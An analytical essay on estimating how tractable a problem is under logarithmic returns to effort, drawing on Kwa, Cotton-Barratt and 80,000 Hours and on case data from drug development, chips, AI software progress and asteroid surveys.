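In *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, Thomas Kwa considers how much tractability can differ between problems if returns are roughly logarithmic. In his imagined conversation, Amy says that cause A is 300 times larger in scale than cause B. Bernard agrees, but says that A might be 100 times less tractable, which would leave A only three times ahead. People say things like this quite casually, but Kwa thinks Bernard is making a very strong claim.

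A problem ten times less tractable than Kwa's 10% baseline needs ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the effort, to get an expected 10% done. Kwa believes that most problems that are solvable in theory are more tractable than this. With 1,000 times the resources, he thinks, humanity would have much more than a 10% chance of starting a colony on Mars or of proving the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics. One doubling would completely solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, but such problems are rarely also important and neglected. Most problems that people seriously consider should therefore have an f between 1% and 100%.

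The rubric from 80,000 Hours goes down to 0.01%, so it covers a factor of 10,000. Kwa thinks a range of two or three factors of ten is enough in practice. They disagree about the rubric's two lowest rows. If the gains from each doubling simply add up, a problem in the 0.1% row would still be 99% unsolved after a thousandfold increase in effort, and one in the 0.01% row would be 99.9% unsolved. 80,000 Hours's illustrations from 2017 all fall within Kwa's range.

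The upper end of Kwa's range is almost true by definition, since nobody can solve more than all of a problem. The lower end is a substantive claim that rests on an intuition about what a thousandfold increase in effort would do. That intuition seems reasonable for the Riemann hypothesis, where the world could in principle pay for 1,000 times as much work. It is less reliable for climate change, where a thousandfold increase would exceed the world's output and nobody has a good sense of what it would achieve.

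One commenter asked whether Kwa was assuming his conclusion. The reply in the thread was that he assumes a single problem's tractability changes little as its funding grows, while his conclusion is about differences between problems. That distinction is fair, but the step from the assumption to the conclusion depends entirely on the thousandfold intuition.

Even if Kwa is right, the tractability of two problems can still differ a hundredfold. That is four points on the solvability scale, which 80,000 Hours considers enough to rank one problem above another with reasonable confidence. If A is at 1% and B is at 100%, Bernard is correct. Kwa's argument gives reason to doubt extreme claims about tractability, but it doesn't justify assigning every problem the same f.

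Kwa also lists exceptions. Returns may be far from logarithmic, as with the heap of rubbish. The problem may be impossible, as teleportation may be under the true laws of physics. Or there may be no plan for solving it. Kwa quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity while he was there because nobody had a way to begin, even though success would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize. A teleportation researcher might do best to study another part of physics and hope it leads to a new theory, though that is unlikely to work.

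These exceptions correspond fairly well to Cotton-Barratt's p and θ. Both writers think that tractability varies modestly among problems that people might solve within a few more doublings, and both accept that it can be close to zero for the rest. It is still difficult to judge whether a given problem belongs with the Riemann hypothesis or with teleportation. The range also fails if someone defines a problem so broadly that it includes parts nobody can affect.

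### When there is more to go on

Commenters under the post discussed a high-school student who has spent 100 hours on a maths problem without solving it. One thought the next 100 hours must have more than a 1% chance of success, because the student might find a trick. Another thought less than 1% was reasonable if the student had already tried every tool they knew. They did not reach agreement, and the answer depended on whether the student was allowed to learn new mathematics. Researchers can learn new methods, which favours the higher figure, though past failure should still lower the estimate somewhat.

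In Cotton-Barratt's model, it is surprisingly hard to make past failure lower the next doubling's chance of success by much. Suppose the earlier problem, which could take between $1 million and $100 billion, also has a 50% chance of being unsolvable with any amount of money. After $100 million has been spent without success, that chance rises to 62.5%. But the failure has also ruled out the low difficulties, so the chance that the next doubling succeeds rises from 3% at the outset to 3.8%. If the problem instead has a 90% chance of being unsolvable at the outset, the next doubling's chance of success after the same failure is 0.6%, which is below Kwa's range. In both cases, nearly all of the pessimism comes from the initial assumption that the problem may be unsolvable. Failure reduces f substantially only if success was most likely to come early, as it is for a student who tries everything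 they know in the first few weeks.

Another commenter tried to refute Kwa with a list of mathematical tasks, ranging from a long multiplication by hand (about 10 hours) to a research question far ahead of its time (100,000 hours or more). The times vary by a factor of ten thousand, but only by a factor of a hundred once the very easy and very hard tasks are excluded, and the commenter ended up agreeing with Kwa. The list is weaker support than it appears, because hours measure difficulty, not f. For example, a student who has spent 100 hours on a task known to take 20,000 has no chance of finishing it in the next 100.

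Neglect can also be evidence that a problem is hard to make progress on. 80,000 Hours says that a lack of effort is a good sign only when other people are ignoring a problem for bad reasons, and notes that many scientists avoid ageing research because they think progress would be very hard. One of Kwa's commenters imagines a different obstacle, in which rules on foreign funding prevent a brilliant plan for reducing air pollution in China from receiving any money. If neglected problems tend to be less tractable for reasons like these, multiplying a high neglectedness score by an average f will overrate them.

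A third commenter called logarithmic returns "essentially an ignorance prior", meaning a belief to hold before examining the problem. Anyone who understands how the problem works should use that knowledge instead, and the commenter gave the COVID vaccine as an example. Cotton-Barratt had already described the general case, in which a task combines a part of unknown difficulty with a large, predictable part.

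Suppose that researching a vaccine will cost between 1 and 10,000 units, with our uncertainty spread log-uniformly over that range, and that delivery will cost another 1,000. Doubling total spending from 500 units to 1,000 leaves the chance of success at zero. Doubling it again to 2,000 raises the chance to 75%, and the next doubling adds only 12 percentage points. Cotton-Barratt also gives the opposite case, where a slow, repetitive method is sure to work at a cost of 100,000 and a quicker one might exist. Returns are then roughly logarithmic up to that cost, where the chance of success jumps to 100%.

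A more basic objection came from a commenter who couldn't see why tractability should vary less than cost-effectiveness. Suppose two problems are equally important, but one gets a thousandth of the other's funding. If the next dollar achieves the same in both, the neglected problem must be 1,000 times less tractable, because it is 1,000 times more neglected and the product of tractability and neglectedness must be equal for both. (The comment reverses this relationship, but the objection still holds.) Kwa's range for tractability is too narrow to allow that difference, so he has to believe that the next dollar achieves much more in the neglected field.

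The reply in the thread is based on the unknown-difficulty model. If nobody knows where the threshold is, the chance per dollar falls as 1 ÷ z, and the small field does offer better value. The commenter suggests instead that the world isn't foolish enough to leave so much very cost-effective work undone. If funders were that efficient, they would keep moving money until the next dollar did equal good everywhere, and a small budget would be a sign of low tractability. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, but we can't tell where from the theory alone, because that depends on how well funders find neglected opportunities.

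All of this assumes that people can tell whether their work helps or harms. One commenter doubts that they can in wild animal welfare, where an intervention can change the size of several populations at once and nobody knows much about how the animals fare. If the work is as likely to do harm as good, doubling it should achieve about zero on average, and there is no reason for f to stay above 1%.

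### All-or-nothing problems

Fin Moorhouse uses the same log-uniform model in *beware point estimates of problem difficulty* and warns about how people reason from a best guess. Work on some problems brings benefits steadily. When people give cash to the very poor, the next 1% of progress is worth about as much as the last, even if the work then stops. Other projects, such as building a railway, bring benefits only when finished, but planners know the cost to within a factor of two or three. Proving a theorem also brings benefits only when finished, and nobody knows how much work it will take.

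For a problem like the theorem, suppose that the rest of the world will put in z₀ and that a group of newcomers would raise the total to z₁. The increase in the chance of success is

ln(z₁ ÷ z₀) ÷ ln(y ÷ x)

The wider the range of possible difficulty, the less likely it is that the newcomers' effort makes the difference.

Suppose that solving a problem will cost an estimated $150 million, that the world will spend $100 million by the deadline, and that a campaign could add another $100 million. If the estimate is exactly right, the campaign is certain to turn failure into success. But if the true cost could be up to 1,000 times lower or higher, the campaign adds only 5 percentage points to the chance of success, so treating the estimate as exact overstates the campaign's value twentyfold.

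Moorhouse concedes that hardly anyone makes the mistake so explicitly, but he worries that some people overestimate the chance that they or their community will be decisive, especially on big AI problems of unknown difficulty. He recommends "moderate fatalism", which means accepting that you probably won't make the difference and doing the work anyway because a small change in the odds is worth so much.

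Cotton-Barratt replied that a point estimate can err in the other direction too. If the best guess in the example had been $1 billion, the campaign would seem worthless by the same reasoning, because $200 million would fall well short. With a thousandfold uncertainty either way, the campaign would still add 5 percentage points. Moorhouse agreed that he should have mentioned this.

All-or-nothing problems also fit awkwardly into the three factors. If we measure progress by the share of the necessary work done, each step is equally tractable, but only the last has any importance. If we measure it by the share of the benefit achieved, only the last step is tractable. Moorhouse suggests estimating the value of a solution directly, along with the chance that extra work makes the difference.

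He gives a further reason for caution, which also applies to other kinds of problem. A mastermind flips a coin and puts one of two puzzles in a box. One puzzle pays $1,000 but has less than a 0.1% chance of being solved in an hour. The other pays $1 and is almost certain to be solved in that time. The average prize is $500.50 and the average chance of solving the puzzle is about a half, so multiplying the averages suggests that an hour's work is worth about $250. It is really worth less than $1, because the $1,000 prize always comes with the puzzle that is so unlikely to be solved. *Biases in our estimates of Scale, Neglectedness and Solvability?* warns that correlations like this can bias a comparison of causes by any amount, and that the bias tends to grow with the uncertainty.

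Cotton-Barratt's other reply is that people will often solve an all-or-nothing problem eventually even without the extra work, so the extra work makes the solution come sooner. In a field that spends $100 million a year, an extra $1 million brings the solution forward by about 3.7 days, provided that other funders don't react. The returns are therefore smooth even if everyone knows exactly how difficult the problem is.

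The size of a field matters even if a breakthrough takes a fixed number of hours of work. Each hour then counts equally towards the total, and *against neglectedness* concludes that every hour is worth the same and diminishing returns are largely irrelevant. But the same $1 million would bring the breakthrough forward by only nine hours in a field that spends $1 billion a year.

Cotton-Barratt said the main exception is a solution that has to arrive by a particular time, and Moorhouse replied that he had been assuming such a deadline. The obvious example is a safety measure needed before a dangerous technology arrives. Even then, uncertainty about the date can make the returns smooth again, because each day saved removes a day on which the catastrophe could have happened.

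Assuming an uncertain deadline instead of a fixed one can change f considerably. Suppose a problem needs exactly 20 more years of work at the current pace, and there is a 1% chance of catastrophe each year until it is solved. The total risk is about 18%. If effort is twice as high throughout, the work takes 10 years and the risk falls to just under 10%, so f is nearly 50%. With a fixed deadline and a thousandfold range of possible difficulty, f was 10%.

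## What measured fields show about doubling effort

If returns to effort are logarithmic, as the argument from unknown difficulty suggests, then exponentially growing effort should produce results at a steady pace. Anyone with good records can check this prediction. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) sets it out and compares it with several fields.

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had already argued in the opposite direction, from observation to theory, in *Scientific Progress* (1978). He observed that first-rate discoveries accumulate at a roughly constant rate while the resources going into science grow exponentially, and inferred that returns must be logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt says he found Rescher's work only after he had used his own theory to work out what to search for, which makes the agreement a little more impressive.

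He also shows how to use such a record to estimate the effect of doubling effort. Suppose spending on medical research grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade. Spending then doubles in about 23 years, and healthy life expectancy rises by about 14 months in that time. The inputs are illustrative, and the estimate assumes that research produced the whole gain, including any part that came from better food or less smoking.

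Most of the evidence in this section has that weakness. When effort grows steadily over time, it is easy to credit it with improvements that have other causes. We also can't calculate f from Rescher's straight line, because f is a fraction of the remaining problem, and science has no known total of discoveries from which to work out what remains.

Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, used nineteenth-century mathematics and physics to test whether the number of first-rate contributors grows with the logarithm of the number of people in a discipline. It did, except in the early phases, when a square-root law fitted better. Under a square-root law, doubling the workforce raises the number of first-rate contributors by 41%, so each doubling adds more of them than the last. This fits Cotton-Barratt's expectation that returns in a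 very young field may be better than logarithmic.

This support is weaker than it sounds, though, because the ratio of returns to investment fluctuated strongly, and the same century of mathematics shows diminishing or increasing returns depending on what is counted. Wagner-Döbler found constant or increasing returns when he counted new formulas, theorems and axioms.

### Drugs, chips and crops

Drug development has unusually good records because a regulator has to approve every new drug. Jack Scannell and colleagues found in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research and development had halved about every nine years since 1950, according to Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2*. In a later essay for the OECD, Scannell puts the fall between 1950 and 2010 at roughly a hundredfold after inflation, which is consistent with halving every nine years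 for sixty years.

Cotton-Barratt counts drug development as support for the logarithmic law, because new drugs appeared at a roughly constant pace. Spending must then have doubled about every nine years, and each doubling of total spending bought about nine years' worth of new drugs. He concedes that running out of easy discoveries may not explain the whole pattern.

Counting drug approvals also doesn't measure how much they improve health. Scannell notes that approvals per dollar have risen modestly since about 2010, but that each new drug now has fewer eligible patients, partly because companies focus more on rare diseases.

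Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, made similar comparisons across the US economy. They measured research productivity as the output of ideas, usually a growth rate, divided by the effective number of researchers. They generally estimated that number by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers. For new drugs since 1970, research productivity halved every 20 years, a much slower decline than Scannell found. The later start and the use of wages instead of prices to adjust spending probably explain part of the gap.

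The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Maintaining that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so growth per researcher has fallen. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort doubled a little over four times while chip density doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of effort still went with about five doublings of density, a 32-fold improvement.

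Bloom and colleagues compare fields using β, the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which output grows. When growth is steady, one doubling of research effort goes with 1 ÷ β doublings of output. For chips, β is 0.2. For the US economy as a whole it is 3.4, so a doubling of research went with a rise of about 23% in total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital). For corn yields, two versions of the calculation give 7.2 and 4.5, which imply rises of 10% and 17% respectively.

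Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a commentary on the paper, accepts that ideas are getting harder to find by this measure but questions why it should be the benchmark. That seems fair, because returns to chip research diminish when measured by growth per researcher but increase steeply when measured by number of transistors. If each doubling of density counts as one unit of progress, the returns are logarithmic.

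The medical cases are closer to risk reduction because their output is years of life saved. For heart disease, publications rose fivefold between 1968 and 2011, while the years of life saved each year showed no large trend. The logarithmic law predicts this kind of steady gain from growing effort. The pattern for cancer is less steady, with research productivity rising until the mid-1980s and then falling, and the years of life saved peaking around 1990. Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some areas new ideas may get easier to find before they get harder.

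The estimated effect of doubling effort also depends on how effort is measured. Between 1975 and 2006, cancer publications rose 3.5-fold, publications about clinical trials rose 14-fold, and the years of life saved annually roughly tripled. Each doubling of all cancer publications therefore corresponded to an 80% rise in years saved, but each doubling of clinical-trial publications corresponded to only a 33% rise.

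### Experience curves

In many industries, the cost of a unit tends to fall by a fixed percentage each time production doubles. This pattern is called an experience curve, and the percentage, called the learning rate, differs between goods. Cotton-Barratt derives the curve from logarithmic returns plus two assumptions: that the effort spent on finding efficiencies is proportional to production, and that improvements multiply, so two breakthroughs that would each halve the cost together cut it to a quarter. Each doubling of production then yields the same number of breakthroughs, which cut the cost by the same percentage.

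He also regards Moore's law as an experience curve. On this view, chips and drugs follow the same law, but chips seem to be succeeding and drugs declining because improvements to chips multiply, while new drugs add to the existing list.

People often quote learning rates of around 20% for solar panels and lithium-ion batteries. At that rate, ten doublings of production cut the cost by 89%. This is the constant-elasticity curve with an f of 20%, but it describes a fall in price rather than risk. Most of the "effort" is indirect effort, since it consists of purchases by customers who want electricity or a car. The learning rate also doesn't show how far emissions fall as clean energy gets cheaper.

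### AI software

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, estimates a similar quantity for AI. This quantity, r, is the number of times software doubles when the total research input to date doubles. "Software" means algorithms, data and techniques for using trained models, so it covers every source of progress except extra computing power. Software counts as doubled when the same hardware can run twice as many copies of an AI system, or when the system improves in another way that speeds up AI research by as much.

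The median estimate of r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research input doubles, is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At the median, doubling total research input multiplies software efficiency by 2.3.

| Field | Doublings of output per doubling of research | A doubling of research multiplies output by |
|---|---|---|
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | 5 | 32 |
| AI software, median | 1.2 | 2.3 |
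| AI software, range | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.3 to 12 |
| US total factor productivity, 1930–2015 | 0.29 | 1.23 |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | 0.14 to 0.22 | 1.10 to 1.17 |

The estimate for AI depends a good deal on judgement. It starts from a finding by Epoch AI, a research group, that training efficiency in computer vision doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden multiply this by two because more efficient training also produces more capable models, then raise the result to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. They cut it to 3 because computing power stays fixed in their scenario, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have ever-larger hardware to exploit. They finally cut it to 1.2 to allow for returns getting worse as software approaches its limits. Several of these adjustments are as large as the final estimate, and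 Davidson and Houlden put little faith in their specific numbers.

The parameter r matters because once AI systems do the research themselves, better software means more research labour, and progress speeds up if r is above 1.

None of this measures safety. Each doubling of software lets developers get more AI work out of the same hardware, but the resulting system could be safer or more dangerous than its predecessor. The scenario assumes that nobody pauses to make sure the technology is safe. If anything, a high r would leave less time for safety work before very capable systems arrive. Converting r into f would require an estimate of how risk changes with each doubling of software, which the paper doesn't include.

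In the model, people working in parallel get in each other's way, a problem that safety research may share. On the paper's median assumptions, doubling the number of researchers overnight raises the pace of progress by only about 23%, while making every researcher think twice as fast raises it by 41%.

### Asteroid surveys

Near-Earth asteroids are a rare case in which scientists can estimate the remaining risk itself. In a status report carried by SpaceRef, Alan Harris of the Space Science Institute explains that any particular asteroid either will or won't hit Earth in the next century. When astronomers find one and establish that it will miss, its share of the estimated risk disappears. Finding asteroids doesn't change their paths, so somebody would still have to deflect one on a collision course or evacuate the impact area.

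Astronomers can also estimate how many asteroids they haven't found. If 80% of the asteroids a telescope detects are already in the catalogue, the catalogue is about 80% complete, after a correction for asteroids that are hard to see.

| Date | Share found, over 1 km across | Share found, over 140 m across |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | about 20% | |
| June 2008 | 79% | |
| September 2014 | | 24% |
| 2023 | | 38% |
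| 2025 | about 95% | 45% |

The 1998 figure comes from Astronomy (2025), and the 2008 figure comes from a commentary by Harris, reproduced in *NEO News (07/01/08) Population and impact frequency* (Morrison, 2008). NASA put completeness at 86% at the time, using a lower estimate of the total. For the large asteroids in 2025, NASA lists 874 found and an estimated 50 left to find. The 2014 and 2025 figures for smaller ones come from *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2025), and the 38% is an estimate from *The NEO Surveyor Near-Earth Asteroid Known Object Model* (Grav, Mainzer and colleagues, 2023). In February 2026 NASA's planetary defence officer put the share at about 40% (The Washington Times, 2026), so these percentages are accurate only to within several points.

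Asteroids over 1 km across could cause a global catastrophe, and Grav and colleagues attribute about 90% of the original impact risk to them. About 800 of these asteroids remained undiscovered in 1998, about 200 in 2008, and about 50 in 2025. The number fell by roughly three-quarters in both periods, but the first drop took ten years and the second took 17. Searches added some 540 asteroids to the catalogue in the first period and 132 in the second.

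Spending on the search for near-Earth objects is harder to measure. Around 2010 the US spent $4 million a year on the search, according to SpaceRef's *Report Examines Options for Detecting & Countering Near-Earth Objects*. By 2025 NASA's observation programme had a budget of $41 million, but that also pays for orbit calculations and deflection research.

As a rough calculation, if spending was $4 million a year from 1998 to 2010 and then climbed steadily to $41 million, total spending by 2025 was about ten times the total by 2008, or 3.3 doublings. Over the same period, the number of unfound large asteroids fell to a quarter of its 2008 level, so each doubling of total spending removed about a third of those still unfound. The NASA Office of Inspector General says that NASA had scaled up the programme rapidly by 2014, so the true total is probably higher, which would lower the figure to perhaps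 30%. Much of the later money went towards smaller asteroids, which makes the estimate too low, while better detectors and computers make it too high.

The impact risk fell faster than the number of undiscovered asteroids because astronomers found the biggest ones early. These do the most damage and are also the easiest to see. By 2008, surveys had found 79% of the large asteroids, but Harris calculated that the known objects accounted for more than 90% of the total impact risk and that the chance of any of them hitting in the next 50 to 100 years was negligible.

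Discovery counts can also mislead in the other direction. Grav and colleagues group each year's discoveries by brightness, which is an imperfect guide to size.

| Approximate size | Found in 2012 | Found in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1 km | 15 | 4 |
| 140 m to 1 km | 480 | 725 |
| Under 140 m | 496 | 2,460 |
| All sizes | 991 | 3,189 |

Total discoveries of near-Earth asteroids more than tripled, but most of the increase came from the smallest objects. Discoveries in the middle size group, which carries most of the remaining risk, rose by only 50%. Astronomers had also tracked almost half of all known near-Earth asteroids for less than a week, so those are practically lost until someone finds them again.

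Between September 2014 and April 2025, the share of asteroids over 140 m that had not been found fell from 76% to 55%, a relative drop of 28%. Grav and colleagues calculate that, at the recent rate of discovery, existing surveys would need more than 30 further years to find 90% of them.

NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope that NASA plans to launch by June 2028, could change this abruptly because it can detect dark asteroids and search closer to the Sun. Grav and colleagues expect it to raise completeness from 38% to about 76% in five years, which would remove 61% of the remainder. It will cost $1.6 billion, about 39 times the observation programme's annual budget. Based on the rough spending history above, that would multiply total spending by five, so each doubling would again remove about a third of the remainder. The match may well be a coincidence. Spending the same money on more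 nights at existing telescopes would presumably achieve much less.

Harris doubts that the remaining risk justifies much more searching. Earlier reports had assumed that the asteroids still unfound after the first survey would kill about 300 people a year on average. He recalculated the figure as 80 before anyone had searched for those asteroids, mainly because new data implied that there were fewer between 50 and 500 metres across. Calculating f from the old figure would have credited the next survey with preventing deaths that were never going to happen.

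Asteroid surveys also can't reduce the total risk below a certain floor, because they leave the risk from comets in place. The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) puts long-period comets, which take more than 200 years to orbit the Sun, at no more than about 1% of the original threat. Once surveys have cut the total to a tenth of its original level, comets could make up a tenth of what remains. NASA expects a complete catalogue of asteroids over 140 m to remove 99% of the risk from undetected asteroids, and at that point comets could make up about half of the remaining risk.

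### From results to risk

In risk reduction, as in other research, the logarithmic pattern is probably a rough guide to how many results another doubling of effort will produce, at least in a mature field. It doesn't determine how much risk those results remove. For example, if researchers have fixed ten of 50 hazards and each doubling of effort fixes ten more, we know how many hazards the next doubling will fix, but not how much the risk will fall.

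| How the original risk is spread | Risk left now | After one doubling | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest hazards are the worst: each ten fixed removes 90% of what is left | 10% | 1% | 90% |
| All 50 hazards are equally dangerous | 80% | 60% | 25% |
| Easiest hazards are minor: the first 40 carry only 10% of the risk | 97.5% | 95% | 2.6% |

Output is the same in every row, but f varies 35-fold. Asteroids resemble the top row because larger ones are both more dangerous and easier to see. The bottom row is a better guide to fields where the worst hazards, such as rare failures that no test reveals, are also the hardest to find or fix. In those fields, a long list of solved problems is weak evidence that the next doubling of effort will remove much risk.

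## What is counted as effort and as the problem

In the example of the 50 hazards, everyone agreed on which hazards belonged to the problem and what doubling the effort would mean. In AI safety and climate change, people can disagree about both. A company that builds a wind farm to sell electricity also cuts emissions, and a firm that makes its AI product more reliable may also make it less dangerous. An assessor who counts such work as effort is considering a much larger increase in work than one who leaves it out, and will give a higher f even if they have the same beliefs about the world. So f means little unless the assessor says which risk it refers to, whose effort doubles, and for how long.

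### Direct and indirect effort

80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort, not indirect effort. In its example, very few institutes try to prevent the causes of ageing, but many biomedical researchers answer related questions or develop useful methods while working on something else. 80,000 Hours thinks this indirect work probably accounts for most of the progress, but leaves it out of the neglectedness score because it is hard to measure and its usefulness is even harder to judge.

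To make up for that, 80,000 Hours expects such problems to get a lower solvability score, because doubling a small amount of direct effort adds little to a large total, and other groups will already have tried many of the promising approaches.

We can work out how much lower the score should be. Let s be direct effort as a share of all effective effort, where a dollar of indirect effort counts only for as much as it helps. Doubling direct effort multiplies the total by 1 + s, so if returns are logarithmic,

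f for direct effort = f for all effort × log₂(1 + s)

If direct effort is 1% of all effort (s = 1%), doubling direct effort raises the total by 1%, which is log₂(1.01), or about 0.0144, of a doubling. If doubling all effort would solve 10% of the problem, doubling direct effort would solve about 0.14%.

| Direct share of effective effort | f when direct effort doubles | Solvability score |
|---|---|---|
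| 100% | 10% | 6.0 |
| 50% | 5.8% | 5.5 |
| 10% | 1.4% | 4.3 |
| 1% | 0.14% | 2.3 |
| 0.1% | 0.014% | 0.3 |

A very low f can therefore mean that other people are doing most of the work, rather than that the problem is hard. In that case, f rises as the direct field grows. If direct effort starts at 1% of the total and doubles ten times, the first doubling solves 0.14% of the original problem and the tenth solves 8.8%, because direct effort makes up most of the total by then.

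The effect per dollar doesn't depend on which definition of effort we use, as long as we use the same one for solvability and neglectedness. Suppose direct effort is $10 million a year and indirect effort is worth another $990 million. If we count only direct effort, doubling it adds $10 million and solves 0.14% of the problem, or 0.014% per $1 million. If we count all effort, doubling it adds $1 billion and solves 10%, or 0.01% per $1 million on average, and the first $10 million still solves 0.14%. On 80,000 Hours' rubrics, the solvability and neglectedness scores add up to 10.3 with the first definition and 10 with the second.

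Mixing the definitions produces large errors. Dividing the 10% from doubling all effort by the $10 million of direct effort gives 1% per $1 million, which is too high by a factor of about 70. Dividing the 0.14% from doubling direct effort by the $1 billion of total effort gives a figure that is too low by a factor of 100.

Even when effort is counted consistently, we still have to estimate how much the indirect work helps. The $990 million might stand for $9.9 billion of general research, with each dollar counted at a tenth of its face value. If a hundredth is more accurate, indirect effort is worth only $99 million, direct effort is 9% of the total, and doubling direct effort solves about 1.3% of the problem. Disagreeing over whether to use a tenth or a hundredth means disagreeing about what an extra dollar achieves, and the choice changes the answer almost ninefold.

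### Boundaries that don't match

The same mistake is easy to make with importance. Some effective altruists work on "improving institutional decision-making", but auditors, journalists, civil servants and many others also make institutions saner. Someone might judge the cause's importance by how much better the world would be if governments and other major institutions were much saner, but judge its neglectedness by counting only the people who describe their work as "improving institutional decision-making". Leaving out the others makes the field look smaller than it is and suggests that the easy improvements are still available.

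One remedy is to define the problem by the work being counted and reduce its importance to match. Another is to keep the broad definition of the problem and count everyone who contributes to solving it. A third is to keep the broad definition, count only the small field, and lower f substantially. Any of these works if the assessor applies it consistently.

People tend to miss effort that goes by another name or comes from funders they don't know. They can also miss past effort, including failed attempts at the same idea. 80,000 Hours guards against this by assuming that even an obscure problem gets at least $1 million a year unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

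Comparisons often use only part of the spending on each problem, such as one country's spending in one year, because nobody can add up all of it. If two problems each receive $200 million worldwide, but the United States provides $100 million for one and $10 million for the other, someone with only American figures would call the second ten times more neglected. Using a single year's figures can also mislead if one field is growing quickly, as can counting only money if one field depends on volunteers. The risk of error is smaller when comparing two similar problems, such as malaria and diabetes, than when comparing an old global problem with a new one that has a handful of funders.

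*There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, a forum post, describes the opposite error. Nuclear risk as a whole may receive a fair amount of attention while hardly anyone prepares for nuclear winter, the cooling that could follow a large nuclear war. An assessor can treat nuclear winter as a separate problem, provided they lower its importance to match the narrower scope. Deciding how much earlier effort to count is harder for a new approach to an old problem. Fracking could reach oil and gas that earlier methods had left behind, so treating it as just more conventional drilling would have understated the opportunity. But earlier drillers had taken some of the best deposits, so ignoring their effort would also have been wrong.

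An assessor can also count neglect twice. If they call a problem tractable because few people have looked for the easy discoveries, the neglectedness score may already include that advantage. If returns are logarithmic, the score includes all of it, because doubling effort takes fewer added resources in a small field.

### The cause-stuffing pump

Someone who wants a cause to look good can exploit loose boundaries. This method, known as the cause-stuffing pump, works on any two causes that start out about equally promising.

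1. Look near A for other problems that are enormously important and almost entirely neglected. Together, solving them should be worth about 1,000 times as much as solving A. They needn't be tractable.
2. Redefine A to include them.
3. Score A again. Importance has risen about 1,000-fold. Neglectedness has barely changed, because hardly anyone was working on the additions. For tractability, appeal to Thomas Kwa's argument in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* and let it fall by no more than a factor of 100.

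A now looks at least ten times better than B, although an extra dollar would still go to exactly the same work.

For example, suppose A is the task of vaccinating 100 particular people, and doubling the budget would reach all of them. A could then be expanded to include another 100,000 unvaccinated people in an active war zone, whom nobody knows how to reach.

| | Original task | Enlarged task, true f | Enlarged task, f held at 1% |
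|---|---|---|---|
| People in the problem | 100 | 100,100 | 100,100 |
| f | 100% | 0.1% | 1% |
| People vaccinated by a doubling | 100 | 100 | 1,001 |

If f falls as far as it should, the lost tractability cancels out the extra importance. Keeping f at 1%, the bottom of Kwa's range, implies that the budget will vaccinate about 900 people in the war zone, even though there is no plan for reaching them.

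This can happen even when the assessor is honest. Someone assessing the governance of outer space may start from the value of whole galaxies, notice that almost no one works on governing space, and assume that doubling the effort would solve at least a modest fraction of the problem. But the work people can do today may affect only a tiny part of what made the problem seem so important.

80,000 Hours warns of nearly the reverse, that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones. Malaria looks more pressing than global health because it is an especially promising part of global health. I don't see a conflict, because a donor can choose to fund malaria work alone, so the narrow score describes a real opportunity. The pump works only when the assessor assumes an f for the broad problem instead of estimating it.

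A broad definition also leaves open how people would divide the extra effort. Suppose a cause consists of ten equal problems with equal budgets. Extra money helps with only one of them, and each doubling of that problem's budget solves 10% of it. Doubling all ten budgets then solves 1% of the whole, while putting all the new money into that one problem multiplies its budget by 11 and solves about 3.5% of the whole. A broad definition is sometimes justified because a single piece of work helps with many of the parts, but it may then be better to treat that work as its own field.

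### What an approach can't reach

Donors fund approaches, such as a vaccine or a research programme, and an approach may address only part of the problem. The part it can't address is a risk floor. For example, cutting future emissions doesn't undo the harm that warming has already done. Technical research may show how to build a safe AI system, but it can't by itself make every developer build one.

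The correction for a floor is simple:

f for the whole risk = share of the risk within reach × f for that share

If an approach can reach only a fifth of a risk, removing 10% of the reachable part removes 2% of the whole. If every doubling of effort removed 10% of the remaining reachable risk, ten doublings would leave 87% of the original risk, and no amount of effort could bring it below 80%. The f for the whole risk would fall from 2% for the first doubling to 0.9% for the tenth, because the unreachable part would make up a growing share of the remaining risk.

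An f of 2% could also mean that the approach has a one-in-five chance of reaching the whole risk and is otherwise useless. The next doubling then has the same expected value as if we knew that the approach reached exactly a fifth of the risk, but a cheap test of the approach is worth much more. A good result would raise f to 10%, and a bad one would show that the money should go elsewhere. If we already knew how much of the risk the approach reached, we would learn nothing from such a test.

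An assessor can avoid some of this trouble by defining the problem as only the part that the effort can affect. In the first case, f would then be 10% and the importance would be a fifth as large, so their product would stay the same.

### One year's spending, or all of it

80,000 Hours' rubric measures direct effort by annual spending or current staff, but doesn't specify how long a doubling lasts, so a doubling could mean very different amounts of extra effort. Suppose a field has already spent $1 billion, will spend $100 million this year, and increases its spending by 10% a year until a deadline ten years from now. Counting this year, it will spend $1.59 billion over the decade, for a total of $2.59 billion by the deadline. Suppose also that returns are logarithmic and that doubling this final total would remove 10% of the risk.

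| What doubles | Extra cost | Share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| This year's spending | $0.1 billion | 0.55% |
| The stock of past work | $1 billion | 4.7% |
| All spending until the deadline | $1.59 billion | 6.9% |
| The final total, past and future | $2.59 billion | 10% |

These four assessors agree completely about the field, but their figures for f differ 18-fold. The effect per $100 million varies only from 0.55% down to 0.39%, because of diminishing returns. Taking the 6.9% effect of a doubling that lasts until the deadline and dividing it by one year's budget would overstate the effect of a dollar almost thirteenfold.

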